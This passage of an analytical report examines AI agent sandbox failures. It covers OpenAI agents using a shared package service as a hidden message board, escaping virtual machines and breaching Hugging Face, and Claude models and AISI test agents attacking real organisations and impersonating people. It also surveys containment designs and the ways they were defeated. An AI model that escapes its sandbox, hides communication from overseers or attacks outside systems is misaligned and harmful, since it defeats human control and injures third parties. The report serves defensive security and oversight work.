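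By then, the agents could already produce the flags without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, in case it rejected flags obtained this way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

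### Five things that went wrong

The first problem was the package service, Artifactory. OpenAI used it so that sandboxes would not have to contact public websites directly, which meant it had to accept requests from the sandboxes and have its own connection to the internet. Agents could also write files to Artifactory and read files that other agents had written, so runs that should have been separate could exchange messages. Agents could do this without exploiting a flaw because the boundary was badly designed, an error similar to giving a container access to the Docker socket.

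OpenAI had also given many of the runs the same Artifactory credential. Agents used it to post on the board, and on 26 June they exploited a flaw to gain administrator rights with it. OpenAI then stopped giving the credential to new runs, but on 8 July the agents built a second board without logging in. Artifactory apparently still allowed anonymous users to create folders, and the agents put their messages in the folder names. If a setting controlled that permission, allowing it was a configuration error in the narrow sense.

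The third cause was previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. OpenAI describes at least four: one that gave agents administrator rights in June, one that let them back onto the internet in July, and two more that they used against Artifactory afterwards. These flaws are closest to enforcement flaws because Artifactory acted as a gate between the sandboxes and the internet, although JFrog, not OpenAI, wrote the code.

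The kernel flaw was different because it was already public. On 19 July, agents noticed that a machine's version of Linux had a recently published isolation flaw, and they adapted an existing exploit for it. OpenAI does not say whether a patch was available, so it is unclear whether the flaw should be called "unpatched". It played no part in the Hugging Face breach, which happened about a week earlier.

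Finally, the responders to the alert of 27 June correctly worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network, but the run continued. The agents kept their administrator rights for another week, until their traffic crashed the service. None of the five causes of sandbox failure used so far covers this, because the mistake was in how people responded after the boundary had failed.

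### What each layer was supposed to stop

OpenAI had several layers of protection, and each of these problems affected a different part of them.

| Layer | What it was meant to cover | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Container and virtual machine | Code that tries to reach other runs or the machine beneath | Agents took over a virtual machine on 9 July, by a method OpenAI has not explained, and another machine on 19 July through the kernel flaw. |
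| Outbound network controls | Direct connections to the internet | They blocked a direct attempt on 9 July, but the agent then went through Artifactory. |
| Package service | Software installation without direct internet access | It carried messages between agents and, through unknown flaws, relayed their traffic to the internet. |
| Credentials | What each run could do inside Artifactory | Many runs shared one, and an unknown flaw turned it into administrator rights. |
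| Monitoring and response | Anything that the other layers missed | The tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff let the run continue. |

The layers were less independent than they appear in the table. Artifactory supplied packages, connected the runs to one another and had its own route to the internet, so a flaw in it could defeat both the network controls and the separation between runs.

The container mattered little to the main breach. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day before any of them took over the virtual machine beneath a sandbox. The agent that tried to connect directly from that virtual machine was blocked. A stronger container would have kept the agents off the virtual machine but would not have closed their route to the internet through Artifactory.

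OpenAI's engineers had thought hard about this layer. On 1 July, Abhishek Bhardwaj, a member of its technical staff, told a conference that agents should run in microVMs because a model might attack the kernel in an "overzealous" attempt to help. He had earlier developed Arrakis, one of the five sandbox products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison. The technology news site The Stack reported the talk after the breach and concluded, from what OpenAI had disclosed by then, that the sandboxes' design was not the problem.

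The later technical report makes that conclusion look too generous. Agents did break out of their containers, and OpenAI did not require microVMs for all workloads in this environment until 20 July. But The Stack was right that the agents reached the internet through a service that OpenAI had deliberately connected them to.

### Unknown flaws or ordinary bad design?

In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that the models had found a zero-day in the package service. A month later, it again stressed that the agents had chained unknown vulnerabilities in a sandbox it had tested and validated. In its technical report, OpenAI attributed the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks and messages from other agents.

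Security engineer Marius Horatau disagrees. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), he argues that agents cannot be isolated if they all share a component with network access, and calls this "just bad design." Browser engineers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, made a similar criticism in July. He told The Stack that agents did not need access to a package proxy. They could ask a person or another agent outside the sandbox for packages, which would then appear in a read-only folder. Agents could not have left messages in a folder like that or used it to reach the internet.

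The timeline supports OpenAI's position that it could not have patched the flaw behind the July route to the internet, because JFrog did not know about it. Finding at least four such flaws in a commercial product is also a sign of capability. The same design might have contained earlier models, and Horatau's title goes too far in denying that the incident is about AI.

The timeline supports the critics on most other points. The message board did not depend on a vulnerability, and it had existed for eight weeks when the July attack began. Agents had also reached the internet through Artifactory in May. On the same day, other agents went online through a separate service, meant to give controlled access to web content, and used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not describe any unknown flaw in that episode and considers it unconnected to the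 July breach.

The decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken over Artifactory. It had blocked the known flaw, removed the shared credential and restricted the requests that agents could make, but the rebuilt service still linked the sandboxes to the internet. Agents were online again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. Fixing individual flaws gave little protection while that route remained, because the agents could find a new flaw within about a day.

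The leaders who handled the July outage made that decision without knowing about the message board or understanding its importance, although a team in the company had seen the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" prompted an earlier response, while OpenAI's blog post of the same day says they "should have". According to The Stack, the Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident of this kind.

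A tool raised an alert two weeks before the breach, so Keirstead, a critic who spoke before the technical report came out, was wrong to think that nobody had been monitoring the environment beyond recording the models' output. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these systems would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

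Horatau claims that the clean-up after the first takeover left behind what another model needed to regain administrator access on 19 July. But OpenAI says the signing key was stolen on 13 July, a week after that clean-up. The leftover material therefore probably came from the second takeover, which OpenAI had not yet discovered.

To get online in the July breach, the agents needed both an unknown flaw in Artifactory and a sandbox design that connected them to it. The design is the more useful explanation, because OpenAI controlled it and could have changed it before anyone knew of the flaws. Yet the rule applied earlier to the 28 product escapes counts a case with both a bug and a design error as a bug. It would put this breach among the enforcement flaws, which can hide the cause that was easiest to remove.

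OpenAI's response on 20 July was consistent with the critics' diagnosis. It blocked ExploitGym, required microVMs, initially denied all outbound network access and then removed Artifactory from the environment. OpenAI also concedes in its technical report that cutting off direct internet access was not enough while agents could reach and exploit shared services.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their environment and using tools they were not meant to use. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This suggests that the switched-off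 safeguards mattered a great deal, but a model that attacks its sandbox less often still needs a sandbox that can withstand the attacks.

### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, among runs that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

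All four incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, the testing company. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not have to exploit anything to get out. This was a configuration error in the narrow sense, since closing the connection would have prevented all four.

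The cause was simple, but the consequences were serious. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

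Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it found was part of a simulation. It has since withdrawn part of that explanation. When Anthropic reran sections of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had also been encouraged that its research model stopped the attack once it realised its target was real, but in most reruns that model continued.

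These findings change the explanation of the models' behaviour more than the explanation of the sandbox's failure. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic had no equivalent of the June alert that OpenAI ignored, because it generally checked only a sample of transcripts from such tests after they had finished.

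Anthropic also examined recent tests run in its own sandboxes. It found no case in which a model had broken the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden external resources, but it found several misconfigurations that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Axios reports that Meta, too, has said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### An incident without an escape

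The UK's AISI had a similar incident in which nothing in the sandbox failed. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking test in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The worst of these was an attempt to slip harmful code into other people's open-source software. The agent posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July. It stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done.

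The weakness was AISI's decision to leave the sandbox connected to the internet, a risk it had judged acceptable for earlier models. AISI says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The incident was not a sandbox escape by the definition used here, because the sandbox was never meant to block internet access. The agents did not try to break into AISI's other systems, and the virtual machines kept the agents separate from them.

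## What would contain more capable agents?

Each cause of sandbox failure needs a different remedy. Stricter settings do not fix a kernel bug, and a stronger virtual machine does not protect a folder that the operator shares with it.

| Cause | Main remedies | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive default or override | Deny by default, lock the settings, check that they still hold | Bugs in the code that enforces the settings |
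| Boundary design error | Treat project files that start programs as sensitive, and remove access to local services | Files and services that nobody thought of |
| Enforcement flaw | Check what a request will really affect, and prove parts of the code correct | Bugs in the new checks |
| Isolation flaw | MicroVMs, fast patching, controls on a separate machine | Unknown flaws, and anything the operator shares |

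### Settings that stay strict

Several products already let administrators lock settings, but a protection can be off even when its setting is locked. In Anthropic's tests, for example, automatically trying to contact an outside address before each run would have revealed the open internet connection.

*AI Sandboxes* (2026) proposes a way to measure containment and sets a similar requirement. Anyone who claims that a sandbox contained a program needs a record showing that the relevant control was active while the program ran. A settings file is not enough, because Claude Code can run commands unsandboxed even when the sandbox setting is on.

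Vendors can also prevent careless settings from weakening isolation. Edera sells a product that runs each container in its own small virtual machine. According to Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, the product ignores a request to share the host's list of processes and refuses to start a container that asks for the host's network.

These measures don't help developers who don't use a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 (38%) ran their agents in a sandbox. Another seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it and 26% thought the benefit was not worth the effort. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and a university, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary developers may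 be lower.

The 33 current and former sandbox users complained most often about networking, having to set everything up again, and sharing files with the host. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, to remove these obstacles. It shares the current folder automatically and makes network services inside the sandbox available on the host. In 23 tests for useful features, SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and three other microVM products passed 12. Prasakis designed both SideKernel and the tests, which did not measure security.

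This convenience comes from deliberately relaxing deny-by-default. Prasakis accepts that an agent may destroy anything in the shared folder or offer a malicious service to the host. This compromise may be worthwhile for someone who would otherwise use no sandbox, but the microVM cannot make the shared folder safe.

### Checking the object instead of its name

Many of the flaws in Cursor, Codex and Claude Code arose because code approved a request by the name of a file or command, and the request had a different effect than the name suggested. A harmless-looking file was a link to a sensitive one, or an option changed what an approved command did. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) proposes object-bound confinement, in which the sandbox bases its decision on the file, program or server that a request will actually affect.

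Commey's prototype for macOS, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), confines the agent itself as well as the commands it runs. The agent cannot open project files, connect to the network or start programs. It can only send requests to a separate program called the broker, which handles each one in stages:

1. The broker checks which agent sent the request.
2. It follows any links and works out what the request would affect.
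3. It allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.
4. When it carries out a file request, it checks that it has reached the same file it approved.

An approval covers one request for one object, works once and expires after ten minutes. The reviewer sees the real target, so a request to read a harmless-looking link that points to the password file is shown as a request to read the password file. The broker runs programs for the agent in a second sandbox, which is built from the same rules and has no network access.

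ZTAC treats project files that can start programs as sensitive, so an agent needs approval to write editor tasks, hooks, or the files that make a folder a Git project or a Python environment. Renaming the folder got around Cursor's protection, but it does not get around ZTAC's Git and Python rules, because they match those files whatever the folder is called. Programs that the broker starts also cannot connect to local services such as Docker.

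The design still requires trusting the macOS kernel and its sandbox, 3,164 lines of Commey's code and the libraries it uses, whoever writes the policy, and the reviewer.

### What 74 attacks showed

Commey tested ZTAC and simpler designs with 74 scripted attacks. Commey assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, so the tests measured the sandbox rather than the model's resistance to prompt injection. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as delivering a secret to a server or planting a program that later ran outside the sandbox.

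| Design | Succeeded | Held for review | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 0 | 8 |
| The same list plus a command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 18 |
| ZTAC's broker, with the agent itself unconfined | 12 | 13 | 49 |
| Full ZTAC | 2 | 14 | 58 |

The command sandbox imitates those in current products. It lets programs read anything but write only to the project and a temporary folder, and it gives them no network access. It stopped none of the eight attacks that planted a file for another tool to run later. Real products have extra rules for some of these files, so the comparison may make the products look weaker than they are.

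Ten of the attacks recreated incidents that had been publicly disclosed, including six of Pillar's seven findings. The command sandbox stopped four of the ten, but only one of the six from Pillar, which was an attack through a local service such as Docker. ZTAC blocked seven of the ten and held the other three for review. This is good evidence that object-bound checks address boundary design errors that ordinary command sandboxes miss, although Commey reproduced the incidents' mechanisms without running the affected products.

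Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret key to an approved server, one in encoded form and the other in two pieces. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for keys, but it cannot recognise every way of disguising them. It is safer never to give one agent both access to secrets and a way to send data out.

The 14 held attacks fail only if a person rejects them. When Commey removed the approval step, 18 more attacks succeeded, the largest increase from removing any single defence. ZTAC required approval eight times in 46 ordinary operations, and Commey did not study how well people judge these requests. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so a tired reviewer could undo much of the protection. Showing the reviewer the real target should help only if they read it.

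### What the stricter checks cost

The simpler designs completed all 46 ordinary operations and all seven longer workflows, while Commey's system completed 43 operations and four workflows. It failed to create a Python environment, to run a build that starts other programs, and to handle a common shortcut for saving changes in Git. Many build tools need to start other programs, so developers would often run into this restriction. The tests used one small Python project, and Commey has not yet connected a real coding agent to the system.

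Speed is a smaller problem. A request takes about 4 milliseconds, and running a short Python program takes 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8. Moving the design to Linux would be harder, because Landlock cannot allow access to a folder while denying particular files inside it.

Commey also found eight flaws in ZTAC while building and testing it, including seven of the kind it was meant to prevent. In one, an agent could get approval to read a harmless file through a link, then redirect the link to a secret before using the approval. Commey fixed all eight, but they show how easily this mistake recurs, even when a programmer is looking for it.

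The list of sensitive project files also has to grow whenever a tool starts running a new kind of file. No list will help with tests and build instructions, because an agent has to be able to edit them and the developer will run them at the next build. Only a review of the agent's changes can catch harmful code in those files.

### Proving parts of the code correct

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that code cannot fail in a specified way. Blain's tool, COBALT, looks for arithmetic errors in C and C++ programs. It turns a suspicious calculation into a formula and uses a solver to check whether any input would make the calculation go wrong. The solver either returns such an input or proves that none exists within the stated limits.

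For example, a program may multiply two numbers to decide how much memory to reserve. If the result overflows, the program reserves too little. COBALT can find inputs that cause this, then prove that a limit on the input prevents it.

Blain demonstrated the tool on two NASA flight software projects, the encryption library wolfSSL and the messaging program Mosquitto. None of the four is a sandbox. wolfSSL's developers confirmed and fixed a problem but did not confirm that it affected security. Blain analysed short extracts of the relevant arithmetic, so a proof covers only that calculation and may miss safeguards or errors elsewhere in the program.

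The method could be useful for the Linux kernel and for hypervisor software written in C. It would probably have done little about the 16 enforcement flaws counted earlier, none of which has been traced to an arithmetic error. They came from mistakes such as protecting a file only if it already existed. A prover could check for such mistakes, but someone would first have to state the intended rule correctly.

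Blain proposes three further layers, which would check an agent's actions, review its output and monitor it as it runs. Working code exists for all three, but Blain has not finished testing whether they contain an AI agent.

### Edera's test of stronger isolation

MicroVMs are the usual remedy for isolation flaws, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends hypervisor isolation as a minimum, according to Marchand and colleagues. Edera reran the researchers' 18 container escape scenarios against its own product, which gives each container its own Linux kernel on the Xen hypervisor.

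Edera reports that its product blocked 16 of the 18 scenarios outright and reduced the effect of another, a kernel attack. The remaining one succeeded because the operator had shared the host's file system with the sandbox. Edera could read the host's password file and change the host's list of scheduled tasks. The company explains that it "isolates the workload, not the configuration that created it".

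Edera was testing its own product and ran only 14 of the 18 scenarios on a live system. It judged the other four from the product's design because they needed old software that the product does not contain. All 18 scenarios were written for ordinary containers. Blocking them shows that a separate kernel removes many known escape routes, but provides little evidence about attacks aimed at Edera or Xen.

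Edera therefore gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside the sandbox, documentation of its design and several days to escape, but the model failed. This test is better evidence than the rerun because the model could look for new flaws, but it was a single attempt by a model weaker than Claude Mythos Preview.

Edera argues that the shared kernel, not misconfiguration, is the root cause of container escapes. Its results support a more limited claim. A separate kernel made several dangerous settings harmless, including full privileges. But the one scenario that still succeeded involved a shared folder, which is a configuration error in the broad sense. Edera's remedy is a policy that rejects such folders before the container starts.

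### A model against a fully updated virtual machine

Tests with a stronger model were less reassuring. In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. Dinaburg works for Trail of Bits, a security company that had early access to the model. The virtual machine used KVM and QEMU, a popular program that emulates a computer's hardware.

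The model escaped three times, under progressively better patching:

| State of the host | What the model used |
|---|---|
| Not fully updated | Recently disclosed kernel bugs |
| Fully updated | Disclosed bugs whose fixes had not reached the software's distributors, or which nobody had labelled as security bugs |
| QEMU and the software it depends on rebuilt from the latest source | Several previously unknown flaws |

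Patching closed the routes the model had used before, but always left others open. An operator who had installed every available update would still have been exposed to the second attack, because the updates did not yet include the fixes.

The model worked for hours with little help from Dinaburg, who mainly restarted the computer when an attempt froze it. On a monitored server, those crashes might have exposed the attack before it succeeded. The test also involved only one computer and a model told to escape, so it does not show how often an agent would do this during ordinary work.

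In the blog post *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) introduced Dinaburg's findings with the words "It won't work". According to the passage he quotes, the problem is the amount of code an attacker can reach, and even giving the virtual machine a display adds to it. This is an argument for microVMs, which leave out most such features. But InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, which runs microVMs, provided only some containment and that vulnerabilities remained.

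Edera's and Dinaburg's results are compatible. Edera acknowledges that its boundary holds only until somebody finds a previously unknown flaw in the hypervisor, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found such flaws in a different virtual machine system. Whether it could find them in Xen is unknown.

Developers can reduce the number of unknown flaws by looking for them first. Of the five engines that Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing with public results, so buyers cannot yet get that kind of testing with any of the three microVM engines. Even with stronger isolation, the network filter still depends on the vendor. Smalley, for example, reported a certificate weakness in Vercel Sandbox.

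### Airlock puts the controls on another machine

If an agent takes over its virtual machine, it can switch off any control inside that machine. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and Microsoft propose moving the controls to a second virtual machine. Their proposal uses a feature of some processor designs that hides a virtual machine's memory from the host and from other virtual machines.

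The agent's machine has no usable network connection or disk of its own. It sends every network and file request to the second machine, called the Airlock VM, which carries out those the user's policy allows. The agent gets fake passwords and keys. The Airlock VM replaces them with real ones only in requests to approved services, so an agent that takes over its own machine still cannot read the real ones directly.

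The Airlock VM also records its actions in an outside ledger whose entries cannot be changed once added. It opens each new encrypted web connection only after the ledger has stored a record of that connection. An agent that later took over the Airlock VM could write false records but could not erase those already stored.

Users have to trust the processor, its firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM, including a Linux kernel. They no longer have to trust the host's operating system or hypervisor to enforce the policy. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of services the policy allows. They also cannot rule out hidden signals between the agent and a hostile host. Airlock does not fix permissive defaults, because a policy that permits too much would still let data out.

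Like Artifactory, the package service in the OpenAI breach, the Airlock VM takes requests from an untrusted agent and has its own network connection, so a bug in either could give the agent a way out. In Airlock, however, the mediator's main purpose is to enforce the policy, and it offers the agent only a small set of operations.

No processor with the required feature was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype. They used an emulator to check that it worked, and measured its speed on a small development board that imitates the feature in software. They argue that it is secure by analysing the design, and do not report having a capable model try to break it.

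Across 12 agent tasks, each run six times, the average time rose 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. Time spent on the local machine rose 33%, but users would notice less of this because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Keeping the ledger added another 4%. The connection between the two machines carried 51–70% less data per second than the ordinary connection it replaced, so jobs that move large amounts of data would slow down more.

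### OpenAI's rebuilt research environment

OpenAI redesigned its research environment after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The new design assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or computer, including through a flaw nobody knows about. Several independent controls are supposed to keep the agent from then reaching everything else.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox and a separate set protects the wider group of computers, so an agent that defeats the first should still face the second. Additional controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach, the change that most directly addresses the July breach.

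Monitoring has changed too. OpenAI is adding traps that reveal intruders and automatic probes that test whether its restrictions still work. It also plans to have its own models continuously search the environment for flaws. Serious alerts now reach staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Under that rule, staff would probably have paused the June test run that they allowed to continue.

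OpenAI described this work while much of it was still under way, and reported no results from attacks on the finished system. The design addresses the weaknesses that the incident exposed, but its success will depend on whether the layers are as independent as intended, since one overlooked service could again connect several of them.

The new restrictions also remove useful functions. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models without live internet access. According to the technical report, high-risk work can use only a cached internet service, and only when a task needs it. An agent that needs a current web page or a newly released package may not be able to finish its work.

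Cutting off an agent's access can encourage it to attack. On 8 May, one of OpenAI's agents received a spreadsheet task with links to files it could not open because it had no internet access. It tried to break into Artifactory to get them. Developers who cut off a sandbox also need to remove tasks that depend on the missing access, or give the agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot continue.

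### Is careful configuration enough for now?

The argument for concentrating on configuration is that closing an unnecessary connection or removing a shared folder takes little effort and works against every model, including those that could also exploit a kernel bug. Airlock, by contrast, needs processors that were not yet on sale, and ZTAC prevents some normal work. Both would also do little for the many developers who have not yet turned on any sandbox.

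Marchand and colleagues originally gave this view some support, writing in a passage quoted by Edera that "correctly configured, up-to-date container runtimes remain appropriate isolation for current models". After the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6-Cyber, this no longer holds for the most capable models.

The opposing argument is that capable models make escapes through rare errors and unknown flaws routine. Operators could once treat the discovery of a new flaw as unlikely because a person may need weeks to find one, but an agent can try many times. With a 0.1% chance of escaping per run, an agent would have about a 63% chance of escaping at least once in 1,000 independent runs. OpenAI's agents did better than independent runs would, because they left each other notes about what worked.

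Which argument is stronger depends on who is running the agent. A developer using an ordinary coding agent with the vendor's safeguards on gains most from switching on the sandbox, closing connections and blocking access to services such as Docker. A laboratory that runs its strongest model thousands of times with safeguards off and instructions to attack should expect some isolation to fail, so it needs separate network controls, monitoring and a way to stop every run quickly.

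Companies that give capable agents access to valuable internal systems fall between these cases. They can follow much of OpenAI's design without new hardware, for example by running each agent in a microVM, keeping passwords outside it and putting an independent firewall around it. An agent could still escape the microVM, but it would find less to steal and would have to defeat another control before it could send anything out.
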